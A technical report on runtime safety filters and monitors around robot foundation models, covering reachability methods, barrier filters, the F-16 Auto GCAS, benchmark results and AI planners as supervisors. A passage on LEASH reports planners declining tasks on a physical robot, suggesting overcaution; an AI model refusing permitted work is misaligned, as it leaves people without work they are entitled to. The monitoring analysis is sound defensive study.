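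Reachability methods calculate every position that the robot and the objects around it could occupy. If a sensor locates a hand to within 2 cm, its data are 50 ms old and the hand moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, then 0.2 s from now the hand could be anywhere within 1.6 × 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.42 m of the measured point. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, use such sets to filter the action chunks of learned policies. A thousand times a second, their filter adds a stopping movement to the next piece of the intended movement and checks that the two together stay clear of everywhere people could reach. For tasks that involve contact, it checks instead that the arm's energy would be low enough whenever it touched someone or something. The robot executes the new piece if the check succeeds, and otherwise carries out the last stopping movement that passed.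 The stopping movement follows the path the policy had already chosen, so the arm slows down without swerving.

The calculated sets are always somewhat too large, because the computer encloses them in simple shapes such as boxes. The error grows because each step starts from the previous step's box, which engineers call the wrapping effect. If every step makes the box 5% too large, after 20 steps it is about 2.7 times the size it should be, and the robot stops for people who are well clear of it.

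Shields come from computer science, where researchers often use them to keep a learning program from taking unsafe actions during training. They work well when the system has few possible states. A mobile robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with four headings and three speeds, has 120,000 states, and a table of permitted actions for each fits easily in memory. A seven-joint arm with only 20 positions and 10 speeds per joint has more than 10¹⁶ states, too many for such a table. A shield for an arm therefore has to work with coarse decisions, such as whether the gripper may open over a person's lap.

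*Context-dependent Runtime Construction* favours Simplex for small computers with tight deadlines because Simplex doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. It is a good choice for the bench arm's safety-rated layer, where the rule fits on one line and engineers can test it thoroughly. An ordinary barrier filter above that layer could make the small corrections, so that the Simplex switch seldom has to act.

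### What the guarantee depends on

The "provable" or "formal" safety often claimed in papers on these methods comes from proofs about a model of the robot. The proofs are usually sound, but they carry over to the real machine only under four conditions.

The model has to be correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount. A heavy load lengthens the arm's braking distance, so the filter should assume the heaviest load the gripper can lift until the controller has estimated the actual load.

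Römer and colleagues also assume that their system measures the position of every moving object to within a known margin of error. A margin of 2 cm covers a hand that the camera sees slightly out of place, but not one that it fails to detect. The filter has no distance to an undetected hand, so it lets the policy's command through. The proof therefore covers only what happens after detection, although detection is often the harder part of the problem for a robot near people.

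The motors and brakes must be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands. An arm swinging downwards can't brake as hard as one swinging upwards, because gravity uses up part of the available torque. The designer has to set the limit for the weakest direction or let it vary with the arm's pose.

The delay also needs a firm upper limit. An average of 20 ms is not enough if the monitor shares a processor with the VLA and occasionally takes 200 ms. At 1 m/s, the arm would travel 18 cm farther in 200 ms than in 20 ms.

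Even when all four conditions hold, the filter prevents only the harms its designer specified. If h is based on distance, for example, the filter will not stop a policy from pouring hot water where a cup was before someone moved it.

Designers also have to plan for the robot leaving the safe set, perhaps because somebody bumps into it. The quadratic program may then have no solution, so the software needs a default command. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a backup controller that brings the robot back into the safe set, but note that once a collision is inevitable, it may be better to reduce the damage. For the bench arm, braking hard both returns it to the safe set and reduces the damage.

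### Conflicting constraints and getting stuck

Constraints that are reasonable on their own can contradict each other. Suppose two people reach for the same screw from opposite sides, each hand is 5 cm from the tool, and both approach at 0.5 m/s. With γ = 5, the gap to each hand may shrink no faster than 0.25 m/s. The constraint for the hand on the left therefore requires the tool to move right at 0.25 m/s or faster, while the constraint for the hand on the right requires it to move left at least as fast, so no command satisfies both.

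Such conflicts arise when objects move or when the robot can't stop. Otherwise, stopping satisfies every constraint at once. One common remedy is to let the optimisation break a constraint at a high penalty, which yields an answer but no longer guarantees that every constraint holds. Another is to rank the constraints. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it may fly through a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. A single system that considers all dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For the two hands, the sensible fallback is to stop and rely on the limits on force.

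A filter can keep everyone safe but also prevent the robot from finishing its work. If a person's forearm lies directly between the tool and the box, the VLA keeps commanding the robot arm forward, the filter keeps removing that part of the command, and the robot arm hovers in front of the forearm. A barrier filter acts only on the present moment, so it doesn't find a way around. In a simulation by Römer and colleagues, a barrier filter kept a learned policy safe but let it finish only 4% of its tasks (see the next section). Part of the solution is to report the blockage to the planner after a second or two, so that the planner can choose another route. This requires no extra trust in the planner, because its new commands pass through the same filter.

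### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best-documented system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

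In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller. The F-16's computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with the terrain ahead. It relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight test base in California, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The F-16 has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which makes the manoeuvre easy to test and familiar to pilots.

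The developers worried as much about unnecessary activations as about missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In order of priority, the requirements were therefore to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts preventing collisions last.

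In 1995, researchers tested how late an automatic recovery should start by having pilots dive at the ground from various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The tests led to a limit of 1.5 s. A recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last moment at which it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 m in that time. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can choose smaller margins for low flying or turn the system off, and according to Edwards AFB, they can end a recovery at any time.

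A robot designer shouldn't copy this order of priorities unchanged. An unnecessary 5 g pull close to another aircraft can kill, whereas an unnecessary stop delays the bench arm by a few seconds. If a system it depends on has failed, Auto GCAS does nothing, but the bench arm should stop. A walking robot is more like the aircraft, since an unnecessary stop may make it fall.

The evidence from testing is good. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the trials were independent, a failure rate above about 0.2% per recovery is unlikely under the conditions tested. The smaller record in service is stronger evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The head of the manufacturer's Israeli branch gives a slightly higher figure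 of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and counting a save requires judging what would have happened without it. In two cases that Popular Science covered, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to fly the aircraft, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late. Such judgements are a reasonable basis for a count because flight data show the speed, height and time of each action. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain is an estimate, not a result from service. Even so, the potential is large, since such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and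 the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The task also suits the method unusually well, because mountains don't move, a map shows where they are, and engineers know precisely how an F-16 flies. The method is harder to apply to a robot at a workbench, which has no map of where people will put their hands.

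Auto GCAS still depends on correct data. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why Taiwan's jets did not yet have the system. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming its absence, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

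## How well do safety filters work around robot foundation models?

A safety filter on a robot arm has to detect obstacles itself, unlike one on a fighter jet, which carries a map of the terrain. Since late 2025, several teams have added such filters to pretrained policies without retraining them. In simulation, the filters prevent most collisions, often with little loss in task performance. There have been only a few small tests on real robots.

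Six projects cover the main approaches. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter called AEGIS to keep the gripper clear of a single object. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends that protection to the wrist and forearm and tracks the object as it moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internals to identify the object it is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it carries. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a metal object away from battery terminals. Römer and colleagues brake the arm along its intended path.

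| Filter | Policy and robot | Hazard | How the filter locates it | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | π0.5, simulated Franka arm | one stationary object | a vision-language model names it; a detector and depth cameras locate it once | about 1.6 s at the start, going by Agarwal's timing of similar steps |
| Agarwal | π0.5, simulated Franka arm and real SO-101 arm | one object, stationary or moving | the same, followed by tracking in the camera image | 1.6 s at the start, then 2 ms per command and 3 ms per tracking update |
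| Park and colleagues | π0.5, simulated Franka arm | every object except the target | an image model tracks objects; the policy's attention reveals the target | 49 ms per command |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | π0.5, simulated and real Franka arms | everything except the robot and its target | depth sensors fill a 3D map | 8.5 ms per update |
| Cao and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulated Franka arm | two battery terminals | the simulator supplies exact positions | six distance calculations per command |
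| Römer and colleagues | diffusion policies and SmolVLA, simulated and real arms | a moving sphere or a person | measured positions with an assumed maximum error | 0.2 ms per check, 5 ms per new path |

π0.5, OpenVLA and SmolVLA are VLAs. A diffusion policy generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and those tested here each learned a single task.

### Results on a shared benchmark

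Four of the projects used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Hu and colleagues built for testing AEGIS. A Franka arm moves household objects while an extra object stands near the target or in the arm's path. A full test takes 1,600 episodes, with 50 attempts at each combination of 16 tasks and two obstacle positions. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Two other teams have since rerun AEGIS and also found large gains, which is better evidence than the developers' own figures.

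The table shows π0.5's results without and with each filter, all with stationary obstacles. The figures for the attention-guided filter are averages over the suites and obstacle positions that Park and colleagues report.

| Filter | Tested by | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Agarwal | 83% → 31% | 60% → 65% | 15% → 50% |
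| AEGIS | Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% → 27% | 49% → 68% | 18% → 54% |
| Multi-link | Agarwal | 83% → 27% | 60% → 60% | 15% → 52% |
| Attention-guided | Park and colleagues | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% | 16% → 57% |
| Full-body | Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 18% → 52% |

Only rows from the same team are strictly comparable. The unfiltered policy is the same throughout, but it completed 60% of tasks in one team's tests and 49% in another's. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, whereas Park and colleagues count contacts. Wilkinson and colleagues discard contacts in which the visible shapes don't overlap. They also changed the success criteria and told AEGIS which object to avoid. Results from the battery and path-braking studies don't belong in this table because they use different tasks, policies and definitions of danger.

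A filter can raise task success because knocking something over often ruins the task, but it can also leave the task unfinished when it prevents a collision. In Agarwal's tests with a stationary obstacle, shielding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper raised the share of safe but unsuccessful episodes from 1.5% to 22%. The full-body filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed no more tasks safely. It is still the better choice near people, since an unfinished task only wastes time. The arm hit something in about 9% of episodes even with the full-body filter, but the benchmark provokes collisions on purpose, so this rate doesn't predict how often an arm would hit something in a workplace.

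Much of the full-body filter's advantage came from protecting the object in the gripper. Without that protection, its collision rate was 23% instead of 9%.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for AEGIS in eight scenarios from one part of SafeLIBERO. AEGIS avoided the obstacle in every episode of two scenarios but in only 32% of episodes in another, where the arm nevertheless completed 92% of its tasks. The paper's own method, which builds the constraints into action generation, avoided the obstacle more often on average (84% against 75%) but in only 46% of episodes in its worst scenario.

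### Finding obstacles with outside sensors

On a real Franka arm, Wilkinson and colleagues map the workspace independently of the policy. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras cover a cube 1.5 m on each side, divided into 1 cm cells. The computer raises the estimated probability that a cell is occupied when a sensor detects a surface in it, and lowers it when a sensor's line of sight passes through the cell to something behind it.

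The computer then deletes the arm from the map so the arm won't try to avoid itself. A separate image detector finds the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the computer clears those cells too so the robot can touch them.

Next, the computer solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution gives every point a number h, which is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive between them. It behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are held at zero degrees. The filter uses h as the control barrier function described in the previous section. It checks h at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and allows only joint speeds at which h doesn't fall too fast at any of them.

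A fine map is slow to process. With 1 cm cells throughout a space 2.4 m across, each update took 262 ms. The team therefore uses 3 cm cells for most of the space and 1 cm cells around the task, which reduces the time to 8.5 ms.

The method's great advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise an obstacle. A forearm, a milk carton and an object that no model has seen before all fill cells in the map. But something hidden from all four sensors never enters it. The software also discards readings very close to the arm, so a hand already resting there at the start could be missing too. If the detector mistakes a hand for the object to pick up, the computer clears the hand from the map.

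### Finding the target inside the policy

Park and colleagues use the policy itself to decide which object the robot may touch. Transformer models such as π0.5 contain many attention heads, which determine how much weight each part of the input gets. The team ran four episodes and measured how strongly each head attended to the object the arm was supposed to approach. They chose the best one, head 3 in layer 12, and used it for all later tests.

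During a task, an image model outlines every movable object and tracks its position. The software adds up the chosen head's attention to each object over several recent frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher merely because they fill more of it. The object with the highest score becomes the target if its lead is big enough, and a barrier filter keeps the gripper away from the others. If no object has a clear lead, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

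Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, because the policy has already computed it. Tracking the objects and correcting the command bring the total to 49 ms, just within the 50 ms between commands. The total is an average over 200 steps, so some steps may well take longer than 50 ms, even on the workstation used, which has two large graphics processors.

This arrangement makes the filter less independent of the VLA. Suppose the VLA at the workbench mistakes a person's hand for the box of screws. Its attention settles on the hand, so the filter removes the hand from the list of obstacles, and the arm may then move straight into it. This is a common-cause failure, because the same error causes the dangerous movement and disables the protection against it.

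An experiment in the paper strengthens this worry. Across 80 episodes, 44 successful and 36 failed, early attention to the correct object tended to be higher in the successes. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success would have the higher attention score 89% of the time. Park and colleagues see this as a useful warning signal, and it may be one, but it also means that the filter's information tends to be worst when the filter matters most, just before the policy fails.

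The object positions come from a separate image model, so the loss of independence is only partial. A designer could reduce that loss further with a fixed rule that no person or body part ever counts as a target.

### Moving obstacles

A filter that locates an obstacle only once helps little if the obstacle then moves. Park and colleagues added 800 episodes in which an object slides to a new position within 1.5 s. The unfiltered policy collided in 76% of them. The collision rate was 71% with a filter that was given the object's exact starting position but never updated it, and 27% with the attention-guided filter. Task success was 69% both without a filter and with the attention-guided one.

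Agarwal tested six conditions, five of them with a moving object, in 3,744 episodes. The filter cut the share of episodes with collisions from 66% to 27%, and task success hardly changed (63% and 61%). AEGIS had collisions in 36% of the same episodes. In the condition with the longest movement, tracking the object cut collisions from 30% to 22%. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and position lowered the figure only to 18%, so better cameras alone would not have prevented every collision. The filter did not protect the elbow and upper arm, and its equations ignored the obstacle's speed.

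Those obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled about 1 cm between tracker updates, which come every 0.25 s. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in that time.

### Why a filter can confuse the policy

A policy trained by imitation learns from demonstrations in which nobody pushes the arm aside. If a filter moves the bench arm 10 cm to avoid a person's forearm, the next camera image may show the arm somewhere no demonstrator put it. Researchers call such a situation out of distribution. The policy has no example of how to continue from there, so its next commands may be useless or send the arm back towards the person.

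Action chunks add to the problem because the policy can't react to the filter's changes until it computes a new chunk. Suppose each action is a small displacement and the filter shifts the arm 3 cm to the left at the third of ten steps. The remaining seven actions then take the gripper to a point 3 cm left of the screw. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this error by treating the chunk as a path in space and steering the arm back to it once the way is clear.

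The filter of Römer and colleagues avoids this problem because it only brakes the arm along its path. The policies on the real robot receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so their inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly. In one task, a Franka arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. Over 30 runs with each set-up, the arm completed the task in 77% of runs without a filter, 80% with path-consistent braking and 43% with a barrier filter. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy didn't recover.

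The simulated comparison is less favorable than the paper suggests. Over three tasks with 100 runs each, the original controller completed 91%, braking without permitted contact 69% and the barrier filter 4%. When the team switched off the safety checks but kept their method of turning actions into joint movements, success was 70%. The braking checks themselves therefore lowered success by only about one percentage point, but combining them with that method lowered it by 22 points compared with the original controller.

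Barrier filters did far better on SafeLIBERO, where they left task success unchanged or raised it. A likely reason is that the arm needs only a short detour around a small stationary object, while a moving person or sphere can force it to keep moving away. π0.5 also learned from much more varied data than a diffusion policy trained on 50 or 200 demonstrations of one task. None of the six projects compared both types of filter around the same VLA, so the cause is uncertain.

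If a safety filter can only slow the arm down, an obstacle that doesn't move, such as a milk carton, will keep the arm stopped indefinitely. This is less of a problem with people, who usually move away. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

### What to do after refusing a command

Cao and colleagues studied this choice in a simulated battery recycling cell. A metal object that touches both terminals of a charged battery causes a short circuit, so they counted a hazard whenever the carried object came within 2 cm of both. They kept OpenVLA unchanged and ran 192 episodes with each response to a refused command. The table shows the results when a rule refuses any command that would bring the object too close to both terminals.

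| Response | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | – |
| Hold still | 15% | 4% | 21% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 43% | 2% | 2% |
| Make a small correction | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| Try a list of alternatives, closest first | 50% | 22% | 4% |

Holding still probably did badly because the scene stayed the same, so the policy kept outputting the same forbidden movement. The small corrections let the robot continue the task but left the object at the edge of the danger zone, where further hazards occurred. This result counts against barrier filters, which are valued mainly for changing each command as little as possible. A collision detector would not have helped either, because two thirds of the hazards in another test involved no contact.

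Retreating suits fixed terminals. Near people it is riskier, because the arm may back into someone else, and stopping is usually the better response.

Park and colleagues' system stops the robot if its filter finds no safe command. In the same situation, Agarwal's current software logs the problem and carries out the policy's original command, which removes the protection at the most dangerous moment. That may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles and boxes, but a filter used near people should stop the arm.

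### How strong is the evidence?

Nearly all the large samples come from simulation, often with better information than a real robot would have. Cao and colleagues gave their filter exact positions, then added errors. A typical error of 1 cm in the size of the carried object raised the hazard rate for one version from 2% to 12%. An error of 2 cm in the position of each terminal led to a lower rate, 9%, because position errors sometimes make the filter more cautious, whereas underestimating the object's size makes it underestimate every danger.

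Errors in naming the obstacle are harder to notice. In Agarwal's work, the vision-language model chose a plausible but incorrect description in 6 of 624 episodes, so the filter guarded a different object. These errors didn't show up in the overall collision rate.

In Agarwal's hardware tests, a small SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it. The reduction in contact is probably real, but with so few trials, the true contact rate with the filter could be from about 4% to 46%. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated a real arm avoiding collisions while it placed a banana in a bowl among clutter and a person and a ball got in its way. These demonstrations don't provide a failure rate.

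The best hardware evidence comes from Römer and colleagues, who recorded no safety violations with their filter in 120 runs across sorting, handover and feeding. Without the filter, the policies committed violations in 56% of time steps, but not all of these were collisions, because the paper defines a violation by where the person and arm could move next. For handover, the energy limit is 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one, which would limit the bench arm's 10 kg to 23 cm/s and 5 cm/s respectively. The feeding tests used a printed face with a cut-out mouth instead of a person, apart from a demonstration with a volunteer.

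Even 120 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 2.5%. If each run lasted about as long as a successful sorting run, together they lasted little more than an hour, which is far too short to support a claim of performance level d.

None of the six filters is safety-rated. Most rely on learned image models, and nobody has counted how many detections those models miss under working conditions. Agarwal runs the policy and the filter on the same laptop, so one crash can stop both. For now, such a filter should run on top of the safety-rated speed limit and stop functions rather than replace them.

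### Harms that distance does not capture

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of dangers in simulation, although they test policies rather than filters. Their 75 tasks cover five areas: grasping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding hands that hold objects, and recognising unsafe instructions. Each area has three levels of difficulty. For unsafe instructions, the model has to refuse openly malicious requests at the first level, foresee physical hazards at the second and notice subtle traps at the third.

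Eight vision-language-action models were tested on physical safety, and two other models on unsafe instructions. Training on varied, collision-free demonstrations made movements safer, but poor paths and misunderstood instructions still limited task success.

A geometric filter would not help with most unsafe instructions. The Libero-Harm test set, described in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), takes a harmless task, such as placing a container on a stove, and changes the instruction so that the container holds a flammable liquid. The movement and every distance stay the same, so a geometric filter that accepts the harmless task also accepts the unsafe one.

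Handing someone a hot pan is similar. The pan has the same shape whether it is hot or cold, and the filter can't keep it away from the person's hand, because the task is to put it there. Limiting contact energy doesn't help, since a hot pan burns even at a gentle touch. A thermal camera and a temperature limit would catch this case, but a knife offered blade first would need a separate rule.

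## Can an AI model be part of the safety layer?

A geometric filter can't distinguish a knife from a spoon. The sensors that testing companies certify today can't identify objects either, so they treat a person and a pallet alike. A safety laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface and stops the robot if that surface lies inside a set zone. Ding and colleagues guard their humanoid with a single-zone light curtain, which halts the robot when anything breaks the beams. The advantage of such sensors is that their makers can specify what they detect. If a scanner detects a dark cylinder of a given width at the edge of its range, it will also detect a trouser leg of that width.

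A camera with a learned model can make the distinction and much finer ones. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a model that is given a video of a child near an electric socket, identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 s. But nobody can list in advance all the cases in which such a model will miss a person. It may miss someone who is crouching or half hidden by a box, and a test with a thousand standing people wouldn't reveal that. Designers therefore have to choose between sensors that stop the robot too often and models that may fail to stop it when they should.

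### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google's planner Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, can call a stop command in the same way as it calls a VLA, provided the developer lists the command among the model's tools. The model receives camera images, and when a person comes too close, it outputs a call to the stop tool, which the robot's own software carries out. Google reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes this as "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". The standards do require this behaviour, but they also require its reliability to be known.

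Google published its results as a chart. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells customer support software, lists the values.

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

ER 1.6 had come out in April, so the score on the proximity test rose from about half to 93% in under four months. As Utomo points out, the older model was built for robots but did worse on both tests than the two general-purpose models. The chart doesn't separate missed people, which are the dangerous errors, from false alarms.

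Speed is another limit, because ER 2's streaming interface accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. Suppose a person is 1.5 m from the bench arm and walking toward it at 1.6 m/s when the camera takes a picture. The model correctly reports that nobody is within a metre, but the person reaches the arm 0.94 s later, before the next picture. Developers also access ER 2 through an online interface, so the pictures and the stop command both cross a network that can fail. Google scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August, a month after its successor appeared. An assessor who spends a year on a safety function needs the model to stay available and unchanged for much longer than a year.

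Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The launch posts give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety report. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, notes that the test checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify a complete system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

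DeepMind's safety page for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 calls the stopping feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". That still holds for ER 2, whose model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A protective stop for people is such a use, so a developer may add ER 2's stop to rated safeguards but can't rely on it to replace one.

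A newer version followed on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, Google trained the model to identify people, babies and pets, and says the robot can change its path around hazards while it works. Steering around a person is harder to verify than stopping, because the new path also has to be safe.

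### Can a language model supervise a robot?

A year earlier, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) had studied the underlying question in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They built a test called ASIMOV-2.0 from reports of real injuries and from operating rules for robots, using image and video generators to turn these into scenes that change from safe to unsafe. One part tests whether models can assess how severe an injury could be, another whether they stay within the limits of a particular robot body, and a third whether they detect danger developing in a video.

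On the second part, according to *ARC*, no major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, got its violation rate below 30% when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and what the camera showed. Jindal and colleagues then trained models to reason explicitly about such limits, which improved the results. ER 2's 97.9% for following safety instructions suggests that this weakness has shrunk considerably, though the two figures may come from different tests.

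*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid robot near people. The researchers made the rules as plain as they could. For example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its top speed if a person is within 1 m, and it must make a protective stop if its camera disconnects. The model receives the rules once, at the start, and has to keep applying them.

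The paper states that no safety rule depends on the accuracy of the depth camera, which is not safety-rated. That is hard to accept, since the robot slows and stops at distances that this camera measures. If the camera stays connected but reports 1.5 m when the person is 0.8 m away, the rule about disconnection doesn't apply. The monitor that checks the model's compliance reads the same distances, so it would not detect the error. A simpler design would put the rule, which needs only one number for distance and one for speed, in a line of code on a safety controller, which would still apply it after an hour.

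Language models may be more useful for writing such checks than for carrying them out. In *Tripwire* (2026), an AI agent writes small monitoring programs for the task at hand, which interrupt the robot's policy when their condition is met. One published example trips when the wrist camera shows a person at the gripper, and also when the answers it needs are unreadable. This division of labour makes sense because a tool call by the agent took about 5 s with Claude Opus 5.5, and the bench arm could travel 5 m in that time.

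Over 168 scenes, one policy touched the person in 86 episodes on its own, in 66 with an ordinary AI agent supervising it, and in 32 with the tripwires. That is a large improvement, but contact still occurred in roughly one scene out of five. The tripwire programs are also new each time, so nobody has reviewed them before the robot moves. They can still usefully reduce the number of dangerous moments that reach the rated safeguards below.

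*LEASH* (2026) adds three safety checks to AI planners, which costs about half a cent per run and takes at most 3.6% more time for the two planners timed. Its tests without these checks also raise doubt about whether simulation predicts how planners behave on a physical robot when a person is present. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. On a physical robot, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the arm. The paper suggests that built-in safety rules may make the models overcautious around people.

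Each planner ran each task only once on the real machine, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result shows that a planner's behaviour in simulation may be a poor guide to its behaviour there. The change was in the safe direction this time, but the next one might not be.

### How many people may a detector miss?

Suppose a camera model watches the bench and misses 1 approaching person in 1,000, far better than a 93% score would suggest. If someone reaches for the screws 20 times an hour, the model misses a person 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 times an hour, or once every 50 hours. PL d permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the model's rate is 20,000 times too high. To meet that limit, it could miss at most 1 approach in 20 million.

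The comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because the hourly rates in the standard cover equipment breakdowns, whereas a model can miss someone even when every part of it works as designed. But the person at the bench is unprotected in either case.

A second sensor helps if it fails at different moments from the first. The next table assumes 20 approaches an hour. A shared miss happens when the same cause, such as steam or a box hiding a person, blocks both sensors.

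| Arrangement | Both miss the person | Time between misses | Compared with the PL d limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, misses 1 in 1,000 | – | 50 hours | 20,000 times too often |
| Two such detectors, 10% of misses shared | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours | 2,000 times too often |
| Two such detectors, 1% of misses shared | 1 in 91,000 | 4,500 hours | 220 times too often |
| Two such detectors, fully independent | 1 in 1 million | 50,000 hours | 20 times too often |
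| One such detector and an independent sensor that misses 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5 million hours | within the limit |

Two cameras running the same model mostly fail to detect a person in the same situations. A camera and a radar share fewer misses because darkness doesn't affect the radar, but a metal shelf in front of the person may block both. Even if only 1% of misses are shared, they cause more cases where both sensors miss the person than independent misses that happen to coincide.

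The same caution applies to successive images from one camera. A crouching person whom the model misses in one image looks nearly the same in the next, so the model misses them again. A detector that misses 1 image in 1,000 may therefore miss a person in ten images in a row, which would almost never happen if its misses were random.

Proving a low miss rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 approach in 20 million, a manufacturer would need about 60 million approaches without a miss. At 20 approaches an hour, that would take 3 million robot-hours, or one year for 600 robots running 5,000 hours each. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after retraining the model, unless it could show that the old results still apply.

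### What runs on which processor

NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos for Robotics, separates the learned models from the decision to stop. The main processors of its IGX Thor module run the camera models, which turn images into events, such as a person entering the loading area. On a separate "safety island", a program with a fixed list of states receives those events and determines whether the robot should stop, change speed or carry on.

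| Part | Where it runs | Status according to NVIDIA and Agility |
|---|---|---|
| Models that detect and track people | main processors | reference software; no safety rating stated |
| Decision to stop or slow the robot | safety island | hardware described as SIL 3 capable |
| Halos Core, the operating software | IGX Thor | certified to automotive standards; early access for robotics |
| Forklift loading example | IGX Thor and fixed cameras | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept |
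| Digit 5's detection of people | IGX Thor on the robot | under inspection; final certification still to come |

"SIL 3 capable" means that an engineer may use the safety island in a SIL 3 function, but not everything built on the island is therefore SIL 3. If a detector misses someone every 50 hours, so does the whole chain, however good the island is, because the island receives no event to act on.

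The camera monitor that NVIDIA includes deals with part of this problem. It flags blocked cameras and images that no longer resemble the training data, for example because the lights have dimmed. The model may be unreliable on such images. According to Știrile ProTV, robots in Robocurve's tests exceeded the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time with clear camera images and 88% of the time when the testers blurred them. Those tests included instructions to do harm, so they don't measure detection. Still, a monitor that caught every blurred image would not reduce the 27%.

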